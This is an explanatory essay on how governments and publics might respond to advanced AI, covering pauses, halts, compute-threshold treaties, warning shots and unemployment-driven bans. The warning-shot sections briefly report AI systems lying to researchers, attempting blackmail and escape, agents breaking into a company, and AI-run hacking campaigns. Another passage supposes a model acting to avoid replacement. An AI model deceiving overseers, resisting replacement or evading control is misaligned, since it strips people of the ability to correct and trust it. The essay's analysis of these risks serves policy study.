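# How Societies May Respond to Advanced AI: Scenarios and Their Plausibility

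## What counts as a response, and the pathways in brief

Advanced artificial intelligence may bring large benefits and, in the view of many researchers, large dangers, from mass unemployment to human extinction. Governments, companies and the public can respond by restraining the technology, adjusting to it, or doing very little. Researchers who study these responses draw on political science, history and forecasting to predict what people will do, rather than to judge what they should do. They usually analyze pathways, which are sequences that begin with a trigger, such as an accident or a wave of layoffs, continue through public and political reaction, and end with a measure or no action.

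Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several leading companies have said they aim to build superintelligence.

### Slowdown, pause and halt

A slowdown is any measure that makes frontier AI advance more slowly than it otherwise would. A mandatory safety test that adds a month to every release counts, and so does a company's own decision to wait. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote at the end of November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next model (the first stage of training) by at least six weeks.

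A pause is a temporary stop to some AI development, with an end date or a condition for resuming. One example is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Congress has not passed it. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would bar anyone from training or modifying an advanced system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. A system counts as advanced if its training used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This is a training-compute threshold, a legal limit on how much computation may go into training one model.

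A halt is an open-ended stop to the development of more capable AI, by law or by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), gives the most detailed design. The institute regards superintelligence as a probable cause of human extinction. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in wide use, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing AI, but the halt might last for decades.

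A cap on computation may look like a halt but only slow AI progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that progress would continue even if governments set the cap below current levels, because better data and algorithms let developers get more from the same computation. Scher and colleagues expect the same, so their treaty also restricts research on algorithms.

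Whether a measure is a pause or a halt depends on how it ends. Finke observes that a fixed term is easy to verify, but that developers who expect it to lapse can spend the interval preparing to race. A condition such as expert consensus that superintelligence is safe to build is tied more closely to the danger, but the parties might argue for years about whether it has been met. If they cannot agree, the pause is a halt in practice. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted comes close to this, since it has no end date and would last until development can proceed safely. Finke surveyed older agreements on nuclear arms, biological weapons and the environment and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave early.

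These measures all limit the development of AI, but others limit its use. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts an example. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and finished restoring them on 1 July. The order restricted access to finished models but left the company free to train new ones.

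The distinction between development and use is getting harder to keep, because AI companies now use their models to do AI research. Amodei made a second promise in November that limits use but affects only development. Under it, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on that model's successors.

### Who can respond, and how far a response reaches

Voters act mostly through elections, but in parts of the United States they also decide questions directly. In November 2026, local ballots included about 45 measures on data centres, the buildings that house AI computing, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The main reasons were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Few of those voters were judging AI research, so it would be a mistake to count them as supporters of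 a halt.

Legislatures can write lasting rules, but they work slowly. Executive branches can act within hours if they find an existing power that fits, as the Commerce Department did in June with export controls. Security agencies can restrict exports and watch foreign data centres, and Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies also track down AI chips. A judge can order a company to stop, or review an agency's order to stop, but only after someone brings a case. Companies have the most direct control because they run the machines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's commitment to stop developing any model that reaches a critical level of risk the company cannot reduce. It also criticizes Meta for not explaining how it would withdraw a model already in use.

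Legal power to stop an AI system is rare. Perez examined forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when the system may run again.

A response by one country may not bind the rest. The June order reached users all over the world because an American company ran the models. The US government has no comparable control over a model that a Chinese company trains, or over one that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. If the United States and China both stopped, but the stop was not enforced elsewhere, Scher and colleagues estimate that the next developer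 would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures measure how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present position. It is much less clear how fast the follower would move after that, with nobody ahead to copy. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that Sanders and Casar's bill addresses the problem of other countries continuing by calling for international agreements to keep them from building superintelligence.

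### Why the date matters

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, by the company's own count, up from low single digits in January 2025. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. A major law can easily take a year or two to pass, so a measure that would have worked when drafted may take effect after the point of no return, when restraint would no longer be feasible or effective. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

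### Why a shock alone may change nothing

Even a very bad event often fails to make governments act, and political scientists have a standard account of why. John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that three streams run through a political system more or less independently. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, gives a short primer. In the problem stream, issues compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, people inside and outside government develop proposals, sometimes years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Large changes can pass in a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Somebody usually has to connect the three, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

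For example, suppose an AI system that runs payments for a country's largest bank locks two million people out of their accounts for four days. Everyone agrees there is a problem, but the bank and the AI company blame each other, no ministry has a draft law ready, and the governing party has just promised tax breaks to AI firms. Parliament orders an inquiry. Eleven months later, the inquiry recommends a licensing system, but floods dominate the news that week and no law passes.

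Now suppose a licensing bill already exists, with its costs worked out, and a minister has wanted to pass it for two years. The same four days may be enough to pass it. If the only bill available is a tax on data centres, Parliament may well pass that instead, though it would do nothing to prevent another lockout. Proposals often exist before the problems they end up attached to, and what a government does after a shock depends heavily on which proposals are already prepared.

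Research on real events is consistent with this. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that crises and accidents do not automatically open policy windows. They are more likely to do so when the causes and harms are clear, the public already cared about the issue, and organised groups are ready to act. Later scholars distinguish between a window that opens when a proposal reaches the agenda and a second that opens when a government can adopt it. Vetoes and party numbers affect the second, and many proposals that reach the agenda are never adopted.

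Kingdon's streams are more useful as a checklist of what a pathway needs than as a way to predict one. Scholars have applied the framework loosely, as DeLeo and colleagues concede, and a review they quote found that its users use the same terms without agreeing on their definitions. A policy window is also much easier to recognise after a law has passed.

Salience also belongs on that checklist. It is how much an issue matters to voters or officials compared with other issues, as distinct from their opinion of it. A person may tell a pollster that AI development should stop but vote based on rents. Signé describes a 2024 study in which Schiff found that public discussion of AI on social media shaped the agenda of the US Congress when it concerned economics but not when it concerned ethics, even though lawmakers themselves were paying more attention to ethics. This is one study of one legislature,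 but it gives some reason to think that lawmakers respond more readily to public worries about jobs than to worries about ethics.

### The pathways

In the first pathway, an AI system causes or nearly causes a disaster, the public becomes alarmed, and the government imposes limits it would have rejected a month before. Advocates of restraint often hope for a warning shot, an event short of irreversible catastrophe that makes extreme AI risk evident to the public or to governments. The bank failure above might not qualify, because everyone could blame it on careless banking and learn nothing from it about extreme risk.

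A halt could also follow an economic shock. AI might eliminate many jobs quickly, or investors might lose faith in AI companies and cause a market crash. Angry voters might then demand a halt, even if they have no opinion about superintelligence.

Broad awareness can develop without a single major event, as expert warnings, small incidents and everyday experience with capable systems accumulate. Eventually most people accept that the risks are serious, and politicians find it safer to restrain AI than to put off acting. Scher and colleagues rely partly on this pathway when they predict that other countries will sign their treaty once those countries understand the risks better.

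Security agencies might act before the public has formed any view. Officials would conclude that AI, or a rival's AI, threatens national survival and claim exceptional powers on that ground, which international relations scholars call securitisation. The result could equally be strict limits or a government project that moves faster than the companies did.

Societies may also adapt while AI development continues. Governments would retrain workers, strengthen defences against cyberattack, rewrite liability law and draw up emergency plans. Chan and colleagues recommend such preparations, but also recommend tools for slowing AI research.

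The last pathway is inaction. Governments hold hearings and publish principles, but deadlock, lobbying or competing crises keep them from passing anything that changes what developers do. This outcome is easy to leave out of a scenario because it can happen without anyone choosing it.

These pathways can combine. A market crash may draw public attention to AI just as a security agency is seeking public support, and a pause that follows an accident may become a halt as awareness spreads. The pathways can also interfere with each other. Generous unemployment benefits might ease public anger over an economic shock and remove the pressure for a halt. A weak law passed in haste might use up the political opportunity to pass a stronger one.

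### Three senses of "plausible"

Writers often call one of these pathways plausible, which can mean at least three things. The pathway may be coherent, meaning that each step could lead to the next and nothing known rules it out. It may be precedented, meaning that societies have done something similar before. Or it may be probable, a claim that ideally comes with a numerical estimate.

Sources often do not say which they mean. Finke writes that public support for limiting AI "appears plausible" in countries with polling data. That could mean that polls already show support, or that support would probably survive once the limits required people to give something up. Chan and colleagues are more careful about the intelligence explosion in their title, a sudden acceleration in which AI speeds up its own development. They call the route to it coherent and consistent with the evidence, without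 calling it likely. Scher and colleagues believe that their treaty would work if governments adopted it today, but they also say that the political will does not exist, which makes the treaty coherent but, on their own account, improbable for now.

A coherent pathway is often less probable than it seems. If a pathway has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the step before it has happened, then each step is likely but the whole sequence has only about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). An outcome can still be more likely than any one pathway to it, because the chances of all the pathways to it add up. A halt, for example, could follow a bank failure or years of expert warnings.

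## Reaction to a harmful event

Many people expect governments to restrain AI only after it has visibly hurt someone, mostly because of politicians' incentives. AI brings money and prestige now, while its worst dangers are still predictions, so a minister who restrains it early gives up sure benefits to prevent a harm voters cannot see. After a disaster, a minister who does nothing also loses votes. This pathway works only if the disaster comes early enough for restraint to help and the public draws a particular conclusion from it.

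### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that such a moment would come. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. It begins with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968. They had groups of three students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did not report it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference.

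The usual explanation is that each student tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people looking calm. A fire alarm solves this problem. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so people can leave without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky claims that nothing short of AGI itself will act as a fire alarm for AI, a signal that makes it socially acceptable to react. Experts have failed to see breakthroughs coming even when they were about to make them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People can also explain away each milestone, because the early signs, which Yudkowsky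 compares to smoke, are "always going to be arguable". When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought.

He adds what he calls the law of continued failure. A country careless enough to protect every bank account with an unencrypted nine-digit number will not fix the problem after thieves leak a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to fix it would not have built the system that way. By the same reasoning, governments that neglect AI risk now will mishandle the next warning.

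Yudkowsky was answering people who wanted to postpone safety research until AGI looked close, so most of the essay is about signs of progress rather than accidents. The law of continued failure does apply to accidents, but it is the weakest part of the essay. Taken literally, it would rule out most reforms that have followed disasters. Yudkowsky exempts institutions that already do most things right, but people can easily disagree about which institutions those are. Talking about AGI has also become much less embarrassing since 2017, as the companies' stated aims and the bill in Congress show. Yudkowsky expected some of this when AGI was near, but he also expected experts to keep disagreeing.

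### A mishap that delays AI by decades

Yudkowsky allowed that a general panic might happen, but he thought a Hollywood film might set it off and that it would focus on fairly trivial dangers. The blogger Trevor Klee argued in 2022 that a panic like that would be enough. He put the chance of AGI arriving by 2043 at 2%, in an entry to a contest in which the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who changed its own estimate of 20%.

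Klee predicted that before AGI, companies will sell less capable systems that take over particular jobs, and that one of these will have a well-publicised mishap. He expected the resulting public anger and regulation to delay AGI by at least a few decades. His model was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It killed nobody, but it came twelve days after the release of a film about a reactor accident, and the United States then authorised no new reactors until 2012.

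Klee invents four incidents to show how this might happen. In one, a populist politician uses AI to fill the internet with propaganda, and Congress makes anyone who supplies large datasets verify their customers. In another, an AI security system refuses to unlock a school during a shooting, and parents win a rule that humans must be able to override any AI. In a third, an AI video personality persuades its viewers to riot at a school, and courts hold the makers of the underlying model liable. In the fourth, a drug cartel uses AI to design new forms of methamphetamine, and the Drug Enforcement Administration claims authority over all AI models. AI does not come close to threatening humanity in any of them. AGI is delayed only because rules about spam, school safety, speech and drugs make all AI research slower and more expensive.

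A military accident might have the same effect. If governments came to treat AI as a weapon, only armed forces and their contractors could develop it, and Klee expects them to be slow. He also thinks China would follow the West. Chinese officials would hear Western officials worry that AI might become a rival to government, and China's government has sacrificed economic growth before to protect its control.

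AI has had well-publicised mishaps since 2022, including cases that linked chatbots to psychosis and suicide, but none has led to limits as severe as Klee expected. The comparison with reactors is also loose, because a reactor needs a site, a licence and years of construction, while a finished model is a file that people can copy. But training a frontier model requires large data centres, which neighbours and regulators can block much as they blocked reactors. Klee concedes that none of his four incidents would end AI development. His estimate depends on the resulting restrictions lasting for decades, and he gives no probabilities for the steps in between.

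### Accidents and the cultural plateau

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne place accidents within a scheme of four ways humanity could survive AI, any one of which would be enough. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban research into such AI (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tries (oversight).

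They calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each protection fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. In one illustration, a technical plateau has a 5% chance, a cultural plateau (a ban) 30%, alignment 20% and oversight 10%. The chance of destruction is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48%. If a ban had no chance, it would be about 68%.

A cultural plateau demands much more than a pause, because it has to protect humanity for thousands of years. A ban might allow present systems and forbid stronger ones, though the line between them would be unclear. More radical versions would forbid machine learning or even programming. Governments might enforce a ban through treaties, through controls on the chips used to train large models, or with the help of a taboo like the one against human cloning.

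Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles. People do not agree that AI threatens human survival, and governments and companies are tempted by what it offers. Even if they all agreed it was too dangerous, each might continue developing it because its rivals would. On the lack of agreement, Cappelen and colleagues quote an interview Amodei gave well before his 2026 promises to slow down. He said that wartime governments could make industry serve their needs because everyone understood there was an emergency, whereas the case about AI rested on "a line on a graph".

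Accidents are one of three ways to overcome these obstacles. The others are public reflection, with the abolition of slavery as a possible precedent, and persuasion by AI systems that do not want more powerful successors. An accident might convince people that the danger is real. It might also help rivals coordinate, because the capability that caused it would be an obvious thing to ban.

The likelihood of a ban depends partly on the size of the accident. Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. In an invented example, a small accident has a 50% chance of happening and a 2% chance of causing a ban if it does, a medium one 10% and 20%, and a very large one 1% and 60%. The chances of a ban from each are then 1%, 2% and 0.6%, so the medium accident is the most likely to cause one, though with other numbers it could be the least likely. Great harm also doesn't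 guarantee a ban. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars more than a million, but governments have not banned cars or most of the devices that pollute.

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident would lead to a ban only if AI clearly caused it and engineers had no easy fix. People tend to blame accidents on human error or on a faulty feature that the company can remove. A near-accident might be enough if everyone could see how close it came. They also consider a fake one, which advocates of a ban might stage to frighten the public. This seems unreliable, since exposure would discredit the advocates and perhaps the next real warning too.

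They argue that preventing accidents can be harmful in the long run. They imagine that in 2030 a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, there is no ban, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the tool and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since a given accident may barely change the chance of a ban and would do direct harm. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to make any accident that does occur more likely to produce a ban. This gives them some reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing beforehand, and to hold the whole industry responsible instead of a few bad companies. The scenario assumes that losing the city would have led to an effective ban, which other writers doubt.

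### A checklist for warning shots

In 2026, a group of researchers proposed eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to produce an effective response. They believe that superintelligence built with present knowledge will kill everyone, and they want an immediate halt. They have a reason to be pessimistic about warning shots, since they are trying to persuade governments not to wait for one, but their conditions are still useful to people who disagree with them about the danger.

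| Condition | What it requires | How an event might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible given present knowledge | It depends on an ability no AI system is close to having |
| Timely | It happens while prevention can still work | It involves a system already too capable to contain |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Hackers cut the power for a few hours and only specialists remember |
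| Sudden | Society experiences a single moment | Small attacks become slightly more common each month |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed | Newspapers have predicted it for years |
| Attributed to AI | People blame AI, rightly or wrongly | Nobody establishes where a virus came from |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | People demand better AI for defence |
| Response available | A legitimate policy has well-placed supporters, and easier policies have failed | The only bill on hand would tax data centres |

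Some of these conditions conflict, because an event that everyone considers likely will surprise few people. The researchers did not grade events on whether a response was available, because that depends more on prior political work than on the event.

*How Societies May Respond to Advanced AI* rates an AI-assisted pandemic highly for impact, suddenness and surprise. Such a pandemic is also plausible, since current systems already widen the range of people who could develop a dangerous pathogen, and nobody can reliably safeguard a model once people have downloaded it. The timing is less certain. A severe pandemic might exhaust governments while AI development continued almost unaffected.

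The first major weakness is that investigators may be unable to tell whether AI helped cause a pandemic. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. Investigators could search an AI company's records, but the company may have deleted them or may prefer to hide the misuse. An attacker could also divide the work among several accounts and models, or avoid monitored models. Even if investigators traced the virus to AI, a backlash might not follow. AI would probably help develop treatments and screen orders for synthetic DNA, so people could cite the pandemic as a reason to use more AI.

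There is almost no reason to expect a backlash against military uses of AI. The US military has for several years used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps choose targets, and about 80,000 personnel now use it. Earlier AI made targeting ten times as fast, and language models made it five times faster again, but the change came gradually and partly in secret. The armed forces also see the benefit and little of the harm.

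Armed robots are easier for the public to see. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and footage of a robot confronting a person can be shocking. Yet no step so far has caused global alarm. If police robots suppressed a crowd, people might blame the police department or the manufacturer and ignore frontier AI companies. People also have a reason to want robots in war. Ukraine's General Staff credits them with reducing casualties by up to 30%, and other countries may want the same for their soldiers.

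If an AI system wrote software that let one drone defeat ten others with the same hardware, security officials might be alarmed even if the public never noticed. They might well see the software as a break with earlier technology, but they would probably respond by buying it. The alarm would mostly be confined to governments that knew they had fallen behind.

A cyberattack on infrastructure is the harmful event most likely to be blamed on AI, because autonomous tools leave traces, such as code that changes faster than a person could write it. Such an attack is also likely to happen. In 2021, before capable AI agents existed, attackers shut down Colonial Pipeline's billing systems, causing fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States. AI agents have since done most of the work in a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, and have helped attackers breach nine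 Mexican government agencies.

Cyberattacks may provoke less of a reaction because they lack suddenness and surprise. People have heard warnings about them for years and may get used to them if they increase gradually. An attack would also create demand for AI, as Anthropic argued after the 2025 campaign, because the abilities that help attackers are also useful to defenders. The researchers think this argument could become less convincing if disruption continued and AI-aided defence visibly failed.

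All these events score poorly on backlash, which supports the researchers' conclusion that perhaps no warning shot would produce an adequate response. But they chose which events to analyse, and left mass unemployment and an AI system escaping human control for later work. It would be much harder to argue that an escaped system is a reason to build more capable ones, so the cases they examined may make the pathway look weaker than it is.

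### When the steps multiply

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a harmful event happens in time, a 60% chance that people then blame AI, a 50% chance that the blame turns opinion against AI development, and a 40% chance that a workable measure then passes. With these invented numbers, the chance that every step happens is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 7%.

Repeated events can change this considerably. With three independent opportunities, the chance of at least one success would be about 20% (1 − 0.928³). With ten, it would be 53%. If people learned from failure, so that the chance of passing a measure rose from 40% to 60% and then to 80%, the chance of at least one success in three opportunities would be 29%. If people instead got used to incidents, so that the chance of a backlash halved each time, it would be only 12%.

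Each figure has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget when the steps share causes. For example, the public might be equally likely to be worried or indifferent about AI before the event. A worried public has a 90% chance of blaming AI, an 80% chance of turning against development and a 70% chance of getting a measure passed. For an indifferent public, the chances are 30%, 20% and 10%. The averages are still 60%, 50% and 40%, but the pathway now has about a 15% chance, twice as high as before. The chance is 30% if the public was already worried and below half a percent if it was indifferent.

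Correlation can also lower the result. The events hardest to blame on anything other than AI may involve the most capable systems, which will arrive last, so the most convincing events could come too late.

### Why the event may teach the wrong lesson

An event counts as a warning shot only if it convinces most people, and it may be impossible to know in advance which events will. A commenter in *lc's Shortform*, a 2026 online discussion, called a warning shot "a social construct". This applies especially to near misses, from which some people conclude that disaster was close and others that the safeguards worked.

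Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think the public has already dismissed several warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they list AI systems that lied to researchers, tried to blackmail their operators or tried to escape from their servers. People once said that such behaviour would make the world take notice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as a shrug, though they admit that the escape attempts were rare, happened in contrived tests and may have been role-play. They wrote this before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident was much harder to dismiss as a laboratory exercise.

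In *The Lemoine Effect*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, before the technology justifies it. People correctly dismiss the alarm, then keep dismissing it as the technology improves. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's AI systems was sentient. They think he was probably wrong. A fragmented news environment may make this problem worse. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes political groups whose algorithms show them different versions of reality, so a disaster might never produce the shared understanding that a fire alarm does.

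Even a frightened public may support the wrong law. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies would ask for freedom to build better defences. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies might say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as a missed opportunity. Scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak, yet governments did not agree to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, and the subject became more partisan.

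Writing a good law is also hard when nobody knows what went wrong. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers usually cannot trace bad behaviour to a cause, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. A legislature that acts within weeks may therefore regulate whatever is easiest to describe, as in Klee's imagined cases.

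The risk of bad law is more a reason not to rely on this pathway than a reason to think it improbable, because clumsy rules can still slow AI down. A race between states is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a cyberattack cuts power to a large city for three days, and investigators trace it to a foreign military unit that used AI. Voters are likely to blame the foreign government, and the legislature may respond by spending more on AI for defence. Other governments would also see how powerful the technology is. Klee hopes that shared fear would restrain China as well. Fear of losing control is a reason to slow down, but an attack by a rival strengthens the fear of falling behind, which is a reason to speed up.

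### Preparing before the event

Advocates of preparation accept much of this but reply that the outcome is not fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite the US invasion of Iraq as a precedent. Some members of the US government wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before September 2001, and they used that month's attacks, by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, to justify doing so. Politicians who were ready might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, even if the system involved was nowhere near superintelligent. But a prepared response may fit the event poorly, as the invasion of Iraq did, and people who oppose restraint can prepare too.

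Some of the preparation consists of drafting texts that governments could take up after a shock, such as the treaty by Scher and colleagues. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI asked governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch", the ability to shut down AI development if they later decided to. An off-switch requires less agreement than a halt, because a government can want the option without expecting to use it.

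Other proposals concern detection. A *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology describes indicators and five levels of severity for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The method comes from intelligence work, and the levels are meant to help policymakers decide when to intervene. If officials agreed on the levels beforehand, they would have less to debate during a crisis. They would still need companies to disclose what had happened, and the companies with the best evidence also have the most to lose from publishing it. Other proposals therefore include incident reporting and protected channels for whistleblowers.

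People also need to have heard an explanation beforehand to understand a harmful event quickly. Some advocates want to prepare public statements, expert contacts and a specific policy request for the first 72 hours after an event, before journalists settle on blaming one faulty product or careless company. Others worry that alarming test results will seem normal if they appear too regularly, and suggest that government institutes collect them in a prominent report every six months.

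Several smaller events might together bring about a response that no single one could. An accident could lead to a reporting rule, the reports could reveal a pattern, and after the next accident lawmakers could make a voluntary test mandatory. Such events are more plausible than early writers assumed because of how companies now develop AI. Models can be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so one might try something dangerous and fail. Companies also replace their models often, and a system that expected to be replaced might act before it could succeed.

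The researchers who proposed the eight conditions accept that progress could come from a series of warning shots, changes in public debate and imperfect laws, but they question whether there is enough time. If AI research accelerates, as Chan and colleagues think it could, governments that need a year to respond to each event may get only one or two attempts.

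## A halt after an economic shock

Even if AI never causes a disaster, mass unemployment might lead voters to force a halt to its development, or a collapse in investment might slow it without any new law. These economic shocks have nearly opposite causes, since AI that replaces workers quickly is probably earning too much money to disappoint investors.

### From lost jobs to a ban

In *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred of the University of Oslo argue for using job losses to win support for a ban. The paper is a reply, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who wanted to use accidents for the same purpose.

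Sterri and Skjelbred's pathway begins with AI taking over tasks in many industries at once. Economists disagree about what this would do to wages and employment in the long run, but the argument depends on the short run. People need time to find new jobs and more time to learn new skills, so rapid automation would leave many unemployed. Some might not try to retrain, because they would expect AI to take the new job before they were ready for it. Sterri and Skjelbred call this anticipatory helplessness.

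They expect the unemployed to become angry and radical, as the Luddites did when machines threatened skilled textile workers in nineteenth-century England. Unions would organise this anger, and small businesses and employers' associations might join if AI threatened to ruin them too. Labour movements would then work together across borders. Workers in countries where AI had spread more slowly would see what was coming and join before they lost their own jobs. This coalition would press governments to sign and enforce a global ban on frontier AI research. The ban would freeze AI at a level where it could not threaten more jobs. It would also protect humanity from extremely powerful AI, although many supporters might never have thought about extinction.

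All this depends on how fast automation happens. If it is gradual, new industries absorb some of the displaced workers, and governments calm the rest with small concessions. Workers also stop seeing a common cause, and each may blame themselves for failing to keep up.

Sterri and Skjelbred think this is a better route to a ban than accidents. A company can describe an accident as a technical glitch and fix it, but it cannot easily dismiss millions of lost jobs that way. An accident may also not happen in time to prompt a ban, because a dangerous AI system might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Unemployment would also worry many people who have no interest in AI safety, including union members, and unions might coordinate across countries better than a small group of safety advocates.

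They also consider it less objectionable to allow automation than to allow accidents. Society generally accepts that firms may replace workers with machines, partly because nearly everyone gains from automation in the long run. But they go further than allowing automation, and suggest that people who want a ban might, in the short run, support speeding it up and oppose labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income, since these reduce the harm to workers. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. The comparison with ordinary business is weak here, because this strategy needs workers to suffer and a firm that installs machines does not.

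Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the strategy is ethically dubious and might fail. One group of advocates would have to speed up automation while another led the protest against it, and the plan could collapse if the public found out. Mass unemployment might also increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, and it might bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to negotiate. However, an economic shock could lead to a halt without anyone planning it, so these problems are stronger objections to the strategy than to the prediction.

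### Where the pathway could break

Companies can automate without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. A graduate who sends out two hundred applications and gets no interviews cannot tell how many of those jobs AI took. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson worries that total employment could hold steady even as the labour market is "quietly closing the on-ramp" for young people, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. Young people who are never hired also have no shared workplace where they could gather to protest.

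One dramatic event could still make the problem visible, for example if a famous insurer dismissed 30,000 people and announced that AI would do their work. Office workers across the country would understand what had happened. Journalists can also make a slow trend frightening by telling one person's story after another, as they often do with crime. Sterri and Skjelbred think that a well-founded expectation of automation could be enough to mobilise people, even if they have not lost their jobs.

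Expected job losses may do more than actual ones to build support for a halt. A halt to development leaves existing AI in use, so it would not give a dismissed insurance clerk her job back. It would mostly help people who still have jobs and are afraid of the next model. People who have already lost their jobs have better reasons to ask for income support, retraining or rules that limit how companies use AI.

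American politicians may well offer measures of that kind first. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, predicts that they will push for job creation and encourage businesses to reduce layoffs linked to AI. He does not mention a halt, but he was commenting on a month of ordinary job growth, so his prediction is weak evidence of what Congress would do in a crisis.

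Milder measures also stop working if people have no other jobs to move to. If AI learned new jobs faster than people could, retraining would be pointless. Income support would cost more each year while fewer people paid taxes on wages. Governments would have to tax AI companies heavily to afford it, and a freeze might look less expensive.

Limits on use might also slow development, because companies would earn less from each new model. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt the slowdown would last. They expect investors to keep funding research while they wait for the limits to end, after which companies might release several years of progress at once. That could be more dangerous and harder on workers than gradual release.

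The backlash could also come too late. AI companies have automated much of their own programming, as Anthropic's figures show, while unemployment in the United States remains low. If AI takes over AI research before it takes over most other work, the most dangerous systems could exist while nearly everyone still has a job. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that frontier models are so expensive that investors will want evidence of profits before then. They argue that companies must therefore keep selling products, which should cause rapid automation before AI threatens human survival.

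This reply is hard to reconcile with their view of limits on use, because investors who need to see profits would not fund years of unprofitable research. Both claims can hold only if investors expect the limits to be brief. Companies can also raise huge sums on the promise of future profits, long before their products displace many workers. A better reply may be that much office work requires less capable AI than research does. Consultants could adapt existing models to call centres or claims departments, one employer at a time, while the leading AI companies concentrated on research. But the models would have to be reliable enough for employers to trust, and the improvements that make a model reliable may also make it better at research.

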